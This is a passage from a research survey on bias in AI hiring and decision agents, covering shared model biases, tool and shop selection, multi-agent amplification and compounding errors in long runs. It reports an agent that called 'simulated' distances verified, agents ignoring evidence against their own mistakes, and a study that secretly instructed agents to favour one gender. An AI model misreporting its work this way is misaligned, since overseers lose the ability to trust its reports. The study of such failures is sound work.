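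The results from Bone and colleagues supply some of the information about groups that Hedden and Raghavan assume is missing. Most of the tested models share a bias against older applicants, so these applicants are likely to be at a disadvantage whether employers all choose one model or each choose their own. This weakens the case against monoculture as such, because switching vendors would help them little. It also gives some support to the model-centred view, since developers could try to remove the shared bias during post-training.

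Correlated errors also weaken the argument about information. Using different algorithms across employers, or combining them into one, helps only if the algorithms make different mistakes. If they mostly err together, neither arrangement will find many of the people whom a single model overlooks. Competition won't help much either if an employer looking for overlooked talent buys another model that misses the same people.

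Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that monoculture can make discrimination easier to detect, because a single algorithm determines the outcomes. The pymetrics study partly supports this. Researchers could follow applicants across 156 employers only because one vendor held all the records. They found disparities at particular positions that did not show up in the vendor's own published analysis, which pooled every position.

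### The data that would settle it

No dataset described here follows real applicants through every stage at many employers. The pymetrics records cover many employers but only one stage, and the theorems about sequences come with no hiring records. A better dataset would give each applicant one anonymous identifier across employers. It would record every stage the person reached, the result of each, the software that produced that result, whether the person found a job and how long that took. It would also need a measure of ability that doesn't come from the screening software, such as interviews with a random sample of rejected applicants.

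With such data, researchers could calculate the impact ratio at each stage and for the whole process, before considering any effect that agents have on one another. They would immediately see if a hiring process had an unacceptable overall ratio despite acceptable ratios at each of its four stages. They could also check whether capable people from one group drop out early because of a standard, such as a polished résumé, that has little to do with the job.

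The most useful study of monoculture would compare equally able applicants, some applying to employers that all use the same vendor and others to employers that use different ones. If the applicants who faced one vendor got fewer interviews but found work just as quickly, Hedden and Raghavan would be right that critics have exaggerated the harm. If those applicants, or some groups of them, stayed unemployed longer, that would be the harm the critics predicted. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison for language models, because results from online games may not apply to software that reads résumés.

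Vendors have little reason to supply these records. Bommasani and colleagues had access to the pymetrics data only until the end of 2025, and they worry that publishing their results will discourage other companies from sharing. They suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the European Union does for very large online platforms. New York City already requires bias audits of hiring software, but its guidance appears to let a vendor combine data from many positions and employers in one calculation. Such an audit of pymetrics would have compared the 52.5% and 58.3% recommendation rates and reported a ratio of 0.90.

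## What tools, rankings and other agents add

A hiring agent chooses which job boards to search, reads candidates in the order a website lists them, and may take advice from other agents. Any of these can change who gets an interview, even when the model's weights stay the same. One possible objection is that these influences only expose preferences already in the weights. Experiments on tools, online shops and groups of agents show how far this is true.

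### How an agent picks a tool

An agent rarely sees how a tool works inside. When it needs a translation or a background check, the software around it searches a catalogue for tools whose descriptions resemble the request. The software then copies the names, descriptions and input fields of a few candidates into the model's prompt, and the model picks one.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested what happens when several tools would do equally well. They assembled ten groups of five equivalent tools from an online marketplace and gave seven models 100 requests for each group. Each request ran five times, with the list rotated so that every tool came first once. An unbiased model would pick each tool 20% of the time. The researchers measured the distance from that ideal as

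δ = ½ Σ |*P*i − 1/*K*|,

where *P*i is the share of picks that went to tool *i* and *K* is the number of tools. If one tool gets 60% of the picks and the others get 10% each, δ is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1), or 0.4. In other words, 40% of the picks would have to move to make the shares equal.

Scores for tool preference ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores for position preference, calculated with the same formula, were 0.17 for a large Qwen model and 0.50 for DeepSeek. Where no tool stood out, models relied more on position. Rotating the order of the list makes some of this trade-off inevitable, because a model that always picked the first item would choose every tool equally often and score zero for tool preference.

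Most of the models favoured the same tools, so a supplier that loses business with one model will probably lose it with others. If a hiring agent always searches the same one of five equivalent job boards, applicants on the other four could lose out too, but the experiment did not look for such effects.

Blankenstein and colleagues then changed the tool listings and the model's weights separately. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, scrambling the description of each group's most popular tool shifted about 42% of the picks, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools shifted about 34%. With the listings fixed, they then trained a small Qwen model further on text full of one tool's details. That tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, with nearly all of the increase in the first third of the training. So training can shift a model's choices toward a supplier, although this tool remained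 below its equal share of 20%.

The proposed remedy uses a second model to list the tools that can do the job, and the software picks one of them at random. The original model's weights stay the same. The second model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it missed 11% of the suitable ones.

### Which parts of a listing matter

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, looked more closely at the listings. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. Among 367,174 MCP tools, they found 169 entries named "send_email" that used 78 different sets of input fields. They gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sets of tools that differed in only one part of the listing, and they varied the order of the tools.

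The names and layout of the input fields had the largest effect. When one of two email tools called its address field "recipient_id" instead of "to", the models chose that tool only 1% to 10% of the time. When the field was called "receiver", they chose it 35% to 51% of the time. The models probably took "recipient_id" to mean a code number, since the drop disappeared when both tools explained the field in the same words.

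A tool's name rarely mattered. When three tools for reporting software problems differed only in name, four of the five models picked the first one listed between 79% and 96% of the time. But a difference in ability outweighed position. When the request asked for a copy to be sent to a second person and only one tool could send copies, every model chose that tool, even when it was listed second.

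Blankenstein and colleagues found that scrambling the information about inputs mattered least. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because Blankenstein's team scrambled only the explanations of the inputs, and did so for every tool in a group at once. Li and colleagues changed the names and layout of the inputs, and only for some of the tools, so the models could respond to differences between tools.

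### Agents that shop

Shopping agents read pages that shops and sellers design to influence buyers. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had to choose one product. For each of eight product types, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, randomly varying positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels to estimate how each factor affected the models' choices.

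GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini all favoured products in the top row of the page. The columns they favoured differed: the first for GPT-4.1, the middle two for Claude, and the third and fourth for Gemini. With Claude, a product in the bottom right corner had a 4.5% chance of being selected, and moving it to the middle of the top row made it about five times as likely to be selected. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference to Claude or GPT-4.1 and only weakened the effect in Gemini. Position still affected selection when the models were given a plain text list instead of a picture of the page.

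The researchers expressed each effect as a coefficient β. If a product has a probability *p* of selection, a change with coefficient β makes it

*p*′ = *p*e^β / (1 − *p* + *p*e^β).

The shop's "Overall Pick" label raised a product's 10% chance of being chosen to 24.3% with Claude (β = 1.06), 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered it slightly, to between 7.9% and 8.9%. Sponsors could still benefit, because they may also get a place in the top row.

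Sellers can also adapt their listings to the agent. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one product in each category to appeal to the agent, without inventing features. The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the shopping agent, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini, though three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect. One new title for a mousepad raised its share by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 and 5.3 with Claude, but had no significant effect with Gemini.

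Commercial influence can also enter before products are ranked, through the questions a shopper is asked. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) ran a small test with 40 invented cases, in which one model asked a simulated shopper a question and another recommended a product. The recommending model did not know which product had a sponsor. It chose the sponsored one 40% of the time after a neutral question, and just as often when the questioner knew that the platform would profit from the sale. When the questioner was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the figure rose to 70%. Testing the recommending model alone would not have revealed that the questioner's instructions caused the increase.

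The shopping study's clearest evidence about weights came by chance, when Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one while Allouah and colleagues were writing. They showed the new model the same products, and a slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of selection by 0.93 with the preview and by 1.80 with the final version. One fitness watch's sales share fell by 25 percentage points. The shop had not changed, so the difference must have come from the model.

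### Models that prefer their own résumés

A model can favor job applicants who let it write for them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Each of nine models wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of the résumé. The model then compared its summary with the original and chose the one it rated stronger.

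The bias score is the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human one. After the researchers adjusted for features of the writing such as length, tone and sentence structure, the five larger models scored between 67% and 82%. GPT-4o's score of 82% means it would pick its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Human judges compared summaries from three of the models with the human ones, and each model still chose its own where the judges preferred the human one.

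Whether models favour their own writing over that of other models is less clear. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 16 percentage points after the same adjustment, but when the researchers used human judgments of quality instead, no model significantly preferred its own writing to another model's. Much of the effect may therefore be a general preference for AI-written prose. If so, using almost any of these models would give applicants an advantage over people who write their own résumés.

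Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on hiring. In each round, five candidates entered twice, once with the human summary and once with a summary by the evaluating model, and the model chose four of the ten entries. Averaged over three evaluating models, entries with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. The simulation held qualifications constant but did not adjust for the quality of the writing, so some of the advantage may reflect clearer summaries. Real applicants also use many different tools and usually can't tell which model an employer uses.

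This bias would create a disparity between social groups if some had less access to AI tools or used them less. Xu and colleagues raise that risk but do not measure it.

Two remedies reduced this bias without changing the models' weights. Telling the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the summary cut the bias score from 79% to 30% for a Llama model, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote brought all three scores down to between 23% and 30%. An employer would still need to check that the small models can recognise a good candidate, because the bias score does not measure that.

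### Four studies of agents in groups

When agents work together, one agent's messages become part of another's surroundings. Researchers disagree about whether this makes bias worse. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* reports amplification, as do Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*. By contrast, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, found that groups usually reduced bias but occasionally increased it a great deal. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* contains evidence of both. The four experiments had little in common:

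| Study | Models | Task | Network | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Social Cost of Intelligence* | Mainly GPT-4.1-mini and small Llama and Qwen models | Answer questions to which the right answer is "unknown" | Four agents that all read each other's answers | Share of discussions that end with no stereotyped answer |
| *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* | Eight, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | Decide which of three people deserves priority | Chains and denser networks | How unequally the agents divide their preference |
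| Madigan and colleagues | Ten, in teams of three | Predict income or credit risk | Discussion until the team agrees | Gaps between men and women in accuracy and error rates |
| *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression* | Five, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | Predict which students will fail a course | One agent, two in sequence, or three with a statistical model | Shift towards the gender that a hidden instruction favours |

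In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, agents did worst when each represented one of the social groups in the question. A single GPT-4.1-mini agent in such a role avoided stereotypes in 86.4% of cases on one benchmark. Four of them avoided stereotypes in 84.3% of discussions when they cooperated, 77.6% when they debated and 26.7% when they competed. Without assigned groups, the figures were 93.1% for a single agent, 93.1% for cooperation, 92.8% for debate and 86.5% for competition. Most of the decline came from telling agents to compete on behalf of a group, which few employers would do. Limiting which agents read each other's answers helped. Five cooperating GPT-4o-mini agents scored 81.8% when they all read each other's answers and 86.9% when they worked in a chain.

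The measure is strict because a discussion fails if any agent gives even one stereotyped answer. If four agents each avoided stereotypes 93% of the time, independently of one another, all four would avoid them in only 75% of discussions. A lower score for a group is therefore weak evidence that talking made its members more biased. The paper's count of stereotyped answers over time is better evidence. Among competing Qwen agents, that count more than tripled, with a sharp jump in the first round.

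In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, each agent divided its preference among three people of different ages, genders and races in the same situation, such as applying for a visa. It then passed its figures and reasons on. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which for three people simplifies to

*G* = ⅔ × (largest share − smallest share).

The Gini coefficient scores how uneven a split is. A split of 60%, 20% and 20% scores 0.27, and a more uneven split of 70%, 20% and 10% scores 0.40. In a densely connected network of GPT-4o-mini agents, the final average score was 2.04 times the first agent's. The ratio was 1.20 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.44 for a mixture of the two models.

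A rise in this score may only mean that agents became more confident. If a 60–20–20 split becomes 70–20–10, the same person can still come first, leaving the decision unchanged. Chains of DeepSeek-V3 agents favoured younger, female and Black people, but that finding covers only the last agent's choices, so it doesn't show that the preference grew along the chain. The prompts also told agents to take age, race and gender into account. In organ transplants, for example, an agent might have a medical reason to consider age, but the measure counts any unequal split as bias.

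The same paper gives an example of a small change biasing a group of agents. A chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents treated three visa applicants about equally until the researchers added a sentence saying that young people are often behind innovative achievements. The first agent then favoured the youngest applicant, and the later ones took its reasoning as confirmation. The model's weights were the same in both runs. The paper calls the added sentence neutral, although the sentence praises one age group, and this is a single example.

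Madigan and colleagues had three different models discuss whether a person earned over $50,000 or was a high credit risk, checked the answers against real outcomes, and compared the team's gender gaps with those of each member working alone. The gap in accuracy fell by a median of 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data. The gap in true positive rates, the equal opportunity measure, fell by a median of 80% on both, which is more than the paper's summary of "modest" reductions suggests. But the gap in precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct, rose by a median of 6% on the income data and 10% on the credit data. In the most extreme cases on the income data, it grew to about ten times a member's own gap.

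Such ratios can make a small increase look large, since a gap that grows from half a percentage point to five points has also grown tenfold. The researchers simulated only 12 systems on the income data and 8 on the credit data, so the extreme results come from very few cases. Still, a team's accuracy gap was hard to predict from its members' gaps. Three models with gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 points produced gaps of 13.3 and 13.6 points in two styles of discussion. In another team, members with gaps of 9.5 to 10.9 points produced gaps of 9.2 and 7.7 points. These differences are small in a sample of 488 people, but they are consistent with the theorems showing that testing a system's parts separately cannot establish that the whole is unbiased.

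*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression* gets around the question of where a bias began by planting it. The researchers secretly told some agents to favour female or male students in borderline cases. Writing *b* for a group's predicted failure rate without the instruction and *r* for its rate with it, the score is

(*b*favoured − *r*favoured) + (*r*other − *b*other).

If predicted failures fall from 30% to 20% for women and rise from 30% to 35% for men, the score is 0.10 + 0.05, or 0.15.

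One pipeline had an agent that explained patterns in the data and another that made predictions. In a test with Gemini 3, agents were biased by an instruction to favour women in a maths course. Biasing only the explaining agent gave a score of 0.228, and biasing only the predicting agent gave 0.476. Biasing both gave 0.497, which is higher than either score alone but well below their sum, 0.704.

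A longer pipeline added an ordinary statistical model, which received no instructions, and a judge agent that chose between the two predictions when they disagreed. In this pipeline, Gemini's three agents scored 0.077, 0.103 and 0.008 when biased one at a time and 0.366 when biased together, nearly twice the sum. The paper's abstract emphasises this kind of amplification, but in the same test the combined scores for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen were all below the sum of their separate scores. Claude's agents, for example, scored 0.053, 0.055 and 0.076 separately and 0.090 together.

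The longer pipeline also reduced bias. Averaged over the five models, the bias score was 0.246 for a biased agent working alone and 0.157 for the long pipeline with every agent biased. The statistical model probably explains the difference, because its prediction stood whenever the biased predictor agreed with it.

### Why the group results differ

Differences in the tasks may explain much of the disagreement among studies. Agents discussing someone's income can draw on education, occupation and hours worked, so one can correct another's mistake. When three visa applicants differ only in age, race and gender, agents have little to discuss except those traits and each other's opinions. In the study where a fixed sequence of roles reduced bias in software-writing agents, the agents also had a concrete task with relevant information.

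The results also differ because the studies measure different things. The inequality score in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* rises as agents agree more, whatever they agree on, but a gap in error rates can narrow if they agree on correct answers. In the planted-bias study, the result depended on how many agents shared the bias and whether anything independent could overrule them. To test this explanation, researchers would need to run the same groups on both kinds of task with the same measures. They would also need longer runs, because these discussions lasted only a few rounds and provide little evidence about errors that build up over long tasks.

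### Separating the weights from the surroundings

To separate a model's contribution to bias from that of its surroundings, researchers need to test the same model in different surroundings and different models in the same surroundings. *MALIBU Benchmark* (Mirza, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared different models. Panels of agents scored identical answers that carried labels such as "a female wrote this". Panels of GPT-4o mini and of DeepSeek-V3 both gave higher scores to answers labelled as written by women, and DeepSeek showed the stronger bias overall. The models account for that difference in strength, but the experiment cannot show whether other instructions would have changed the direction of the bias.

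Li, Qiao and Gao made both comparisons in one of their tests of tool listings. Some tools asked for the owner and name of a software project in separate fields, and others asked for them in a single field. Some requests also gave the two items separately, while others joined them. The numbers below show how strongly each model preferred separate fields, with zero meaning no preference:

| Model | Items given separately | Items joined |
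|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.82 | 1.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.47 | 2.78 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.07 | 1.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.67 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 6.05 | −1.01 |

Each row shows the same model weights under both kinds of request. Joining the items lowered every model's preference for separate fields, so the wording of the request had an effect regardless of the model. But models given the same kind of request still differed by about four points. Qwen had the strongest preference for separate fields when the items were not joined, and preferred the single field when they were.

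List order can affect only a model that is sensitive to it, so the model-centred reading is right that some tendency must be in the weights. But a tendency to pick whatever comes first favours no social group by itself. If a job site sorts candidates by surname, that tendency helps people whose names come early in the alphabet. Where surnames differ between ethnic groups, this could produce an ethnic disparity, even though the model would treat two names in the same position alike. If the site shuffled the list for each search, the same tendency would make the choice more random without consistently favouring any group. The bias between groups therefore comes from the site's sorting, and a test that swaps names while keeping positions fixed would miss it.

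Stereotypes in group discussions are easier to attribute to the model itself. The agents in *The Social Cost of Intelligence* received questions with no evidence for a stereotyped answer, so the stereotypes must have come from training. The agents expressed more of them when they competed.

None of these experiments followed job applicants through a working hiring agent. A useful experiment would run several models on the same equally qualified applicants and compare interview rates between groups of applicants. It would test each model with the list shuffled and in alphabetical order, and with and without advice from other agents. If only one model produced a gap, and did so in every arrangement, the employer should replace that model. If every model produced a gap, but only when the list was alphabetical, the employer could fix it by shuffling the list.

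## How errors accumulate when no one checks

A hiring agent might need 50 steps to prepare one application. It opens files, copies dates, looks up qualifications and writes a summary. In the simplest model of such a run, each step goes wrong with the same probability *e*, whatever happened before, and any mistake spoils the result. A run of *n* steps then succeeds with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

Suppose the agent makes an error on 1% of steps for applicants from group A and 2% for group B, perhaps because more of B's certificates come from abroad. The success rates on a single step are 99% and 98%, a ratio of 0.99, which is too close to 1 to cause concern. The chances of completing 50 steps without an error are about 61% and 36%, a ratio of 0.60. The ratio drops below 0.8 at step 22. The ratios multiply as they did across the four hiring stages, but here there are more stages and the gap at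 each is smaller.

The gap peaks at about 25 percentage points near step 69, then narrows because few applications from either group survive. At 200 steps, the survival rates are 13% and 2%.

A tester would need about 2,300 single steps per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but only about 64 complete runs per group, because each run contains 50 chances to fail.

### Adding a reviewer

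If a reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of the errors, the error rate per step falls to *e*(1 − *c*). Over 50 steps, the success rates become:

| Share of errors caught | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 36% |
| 80% for both groups | 90% | 82% |
| 80% for A, 50% for B | 90% | 61% |

Before rounding, equally thorough review of both groups cuts the gap from 24 points to 9. Uneven review widens it to 30, although both groups still do better than with no review. If the reviewer catches 80% of A's errors, the gap widens whenever they catch less than about 59% of B's. This could happen without ill will if the reviewer knows the universities A's applicants attended but not the ones B's attended. Experiments are needed to find out how evenly real reviewers catch errors.

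### Why a small push outgrows random error

Errors can also add up in a score. Suppose the agent gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and adjusts it 20 times. If every adjustment is 0.02 too low for one group, that group's scores end up 20 × 0.02, or 0.40, too low. If each adjustment is wrong by 0.02 in a random direction, the errors partly cancel. The variances of independent errors add, so the typical total error is 0.02 × √20, or about 0.09.

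Over *n* steps, a constant bias of *b* per step adds up to *nb*, while random noise of size σ per step typically adds up to σ√*n*. If the bias is 0.002 and the noise is 0.02, the total bias catches up with the total noise after 100 steps, at 0.2. Someone inspecting individual adjustments would see little except noise.

This calculation assumes that nothing corrects the score. If each step added an error of 0.02, but the agent also returned to the original documents each time and removed a tenth of the accumulated error, the total would level off at 0.2 however long the run lasted.

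In short experiments, scores level off. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), panels of three or four agents scored computer code, résumés or research papers over five rounds. In most settings, the panel's average score changed at most about a fifth as much between the last two rounds as between the first two. But a stable score may still be wrong. In the hiring test, the researchers told one of four evaluators to favour stereotypical candidates for two rounds, then withdrew the instruction. The other evaluators had already picked up the bias, and it persisted through the remaining rounds.

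### What happens after the first mistake

Agents often make compounding errors, in which later steps reuse or build on an early mistake, so the final result is worse than any single step suggests. The simple model misses this because it treats each error as separate. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database agent that fails to exclude deleted records from an intermediate table. Every later analysis uses that table, so all the totals come out too high. A hiring agent could similarly record a foreign grade as a fail in its summary. Even if the ranking step then handled the summary correctly, it would rank the applicant too low.

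Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and in programming and computer use every step was also labeled correct or incorrect. After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3.0% of the time in programming and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%.

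Part of that jump may come from differences between tasks, since a hard task produces errors throughout, many of them side by side. But the researchers also used models to classify each mistake as new or as following from an earlier one. New mistakes fell from 58% of the total in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, so inherited errors do make up a larger share as a run goes on.

Agents recover far more often when something outside them reveals the mistake. In their reasoning, the programming agents overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases, but they still solved the task 72% of the time because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19% of tasks, since they had less help from their environment in finding and confirming a fix.

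Hiring offers little such feedback, and the feedback it does offer may be uneven. Suppose a company's database lists every domestic university but few foreign ones. If the agent misreads a domestic name, the lookup fails and the agent tries again. If it misreads a foreign name, the lookup would usually have failed anyway, so the failure doesn't reveal the mistake. The database then acts like the reviewer who catches 80% of errors for one group and 50% for the other.

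A final check may not help much, because the last step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of the failed programming and computer-use runs. Six leading models tried to find the first mistake and located it in fewer than a third of the runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find it, and that model did better. When it chose among several attempts at the same task, the agent's success rate on one computer-use benchmark rose from 81.8% to 90.2% with no change to the agent's weights.

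*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents to find where the damage began. In the 88 runs from the main collection, it began at a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of all 95 runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. One agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

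Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or plan. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the fault was in the plan or instructions, which the agent would have followed again. These figures cover only failed runs, so they can't show how often agents correct themselves. Another limitation is that a language model annotated the runs, although the starting point it identified was within one step of the decisive mistake in 59% of the runs where a human had labelled one.

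### Runs that go well or go badly wrong

Individual runs often don't follow the slow decline that average error rates suggest. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on reversible edits to documents from 52 professional fields. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by category, then merge them back together. A perfect model would restore the original each time. Each model made ten of these round trips in a row, 20 edits in total, with no corrections in between.

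The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost an average of 25% of the content. Newer models may well lose less, since GPT 5.4 kept 71.5% while GPT 4o, released 16 months earlier, kept 14.7%.

GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content after the first round trip and 71.5% by the end. If every later round trip had removed the same share as the first, only 56% would have remained. About 80% of the total loss came from single round trips that each removed at least ten points. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38% of runs had at least one loss that large.

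*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes the same kind of split in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of confusion and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the model's working memory was. The survey concludes that independent errors are a useful starting assumption but not an established law.

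The pattern is similar when tasks get longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* covers more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, using GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. As the researchers added subtasks, success rates stayed steady or fell gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came very early for website tasks and later for operating system and database tasks.

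If hiring agents behave like this, most applicants in both groups may be treated soundly while a few get a badly wrong result. A disparity between the groups could then come entirely from how often runs go wrong. If 2% of group A's runs and 4% of group B's go wrong, an audit of 100 applicants per group would find, on average, two cases in A and four in B, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

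Short tests may also give false reassurance. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 kept 91.5% and 91.1% of the content after two edits, but 48.3% and 64.1% after twenty. Laban and colleagues compared models rather than groups of people, but two groups' records could also look similar after a few edits and differ after many, for example if one group's documents are longer. For GPT 5.4, each extra 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) in a document lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 after twenty. If immigrants have to supply more paperwork, their files would be damaged more, even if the agent never identifies them as immigrants.

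### Does the error rate stay the same?

Researchers often describe an agent by its time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the agent succeeds at it half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute of human work. At a constant rate, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

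Zhao shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish whether an agent's error rate changes during a task. Suppose the agent has an error rate of 1% per step on half of all applications and 5% on the other half. The average starts at 3%. By step 50, most of the applications with the 5% rate have already gone wrong, so the average among those still free of errors is about 1.5%, although the agent has not improved on any application.

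About 34% of applications in this mixed group get through 50 steps without error, compared with 22% in a group where every application has a 3% error rate per step. This matters for fairness because two groups with the same average error rate per step at the start can have very different results at the end.

Zhao also tested whether steps become harder when they are part of a longer task. A small model, Qwen3-8B, solved chains of simple sums in which each answer fed into the next. In the first experiment, it got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48 steps. With a second model, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chain had 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to explain much of the effect.

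These were small models doing artificial sums, but a similar effect would make long applications riskier in two ways, because they have more steps and each step would be more likely to go wrong. If A's applications take 25 steps and B's take 50, an error rate of 1% per step gives success rates of 78% and 61%. If the longer files also raise B's error rate to 2%, its success rate falls to 36%.

### Within a task, across cases and over time

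Everything so far concerns accumulation within one task, where a mistake about an applicant affects later steps for the same applicant.

Each applicant's case starts afresh, so errors need not build on one another, but the number of people harmed accumulates. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates near 40%, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.7 percentage points. A systematic gap of 12 points stays the same however many people apply, and here it means group B gets 1,200 fewer interviews. Reviewing even a small sample could reveal such a gap before it affected that many people.

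An agent's past decisions or beliefs affect how it treats people later, as in the urn model of police patrols. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how an agent might infer that someone is "likely low income" and store the guess in its memory. The guess then affects every later interaction, and the person cannot have it corrected because no official record contains it.

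*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) reports this kind of drift in agents that chose repeatedly between their own group and another. In one setting, the choices grew steadily more biased from the early trials to the late ones, which the paper attributes to memory and reflection. When the agents believed they were dealing with humans, the differences shrank instead, so repetition can also weaken a bias.

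Errors that carry over between cases need a different remedy from errors that spread within one. Clearing the system's memory before each application would keep mistakes from affecting later applicants, but it would not stop a misread certificate from spoiling the next 40 steps of the same application.

### Has anyone measured a disparity over a long run?

The claim that long agent runs worsen disparities between groups of people is so far an inference from evidence that agents' errors build up and evidence that error rates can differ between groups. No study described here has tracked such a disparity through a long run. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), which examines how agents treat different social groups, lists whether disparities accumulate across tasks as a question for future work.

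Ganesh and colleagues come closest. Their panels reviewed 1,950 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and the spread in average scores between research fields widened over five rounds. The same fields did well or badly with every model. But research fields are not social groups, their papers may differ in quality, and five rounds is a small number.

In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li and colleagues also measured bias at each position in a chain of four agents. Bias grew along the chain, and grew more when the agents could see more of the earlier discussion. In chains with an agent assigned to reflect on the previous answer, bias fell at that agent but tended to rise again at the one that wrote the summary. As with the study's other scores, growing confidence alone could explain the rise.

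Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested five model families in four team arrangements on 120 real emergency cases. In all 20 combinations, the team had the same direction of bias as its individual agents, rating Black patients as more urgent. Every model had an arrangement that widened the gap in urgency ratings, but which one did so varied by model. The study compared ways of combining agents' answers and did not examine what happens as a task gets longer.

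*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu et al., 2026) found that disparities did not rise steadily as the decision procedure became more elaborate. It collected 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage from four models, which were asked to decide directly, reason first, imagine a panel discussion or consider requesting more information. However, each decision took a single call to the model, so mistakes had no later steps to affect, and the researchers say the test was too small to rule out an increase.

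*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared how often agents succeeded in conversations with real users who spoke Standard American English or African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The success rate for AAVE speakers was nearly 12 points lower among people aged 35 to 54, and 19 points lower among those aged 55 and over. The study did not measure whether the gap grew over the several turns of each conversation, so it could come from agents misunderstanding the first request or from errors that built up with each reply.

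### The measurement that would settle it

Researchers could adapt Zhao's design to hiring by giving an agent equally qualified applicants from two groups. They would build versions of the task with 10, 25 and 50 steps, each shorter version matching the start of the longer ones. They would run every version repeatedly without review, then check each step against a known correct answer. For each group, they would report how often the first error occurs, how often another error follows it, how often the agent recovers and how many final decisions are wrong. If about half of all runs succeed, detecting a ten-percentage-point gap in success rates between the groups would take roughly 400 independent runs per group.

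With error rates of 1% and 2%, the simple model predicts gaps of about 9, 17 and 24 points at the three lengths. If the gap is already 24 points at step 10 and stays there, the bias entered at an early step and later steps did not add to it, so the employer should repair the early step. If both groups have the same rate of first errors but the gap still widens, the agent is recovering from errors less often for one of them.

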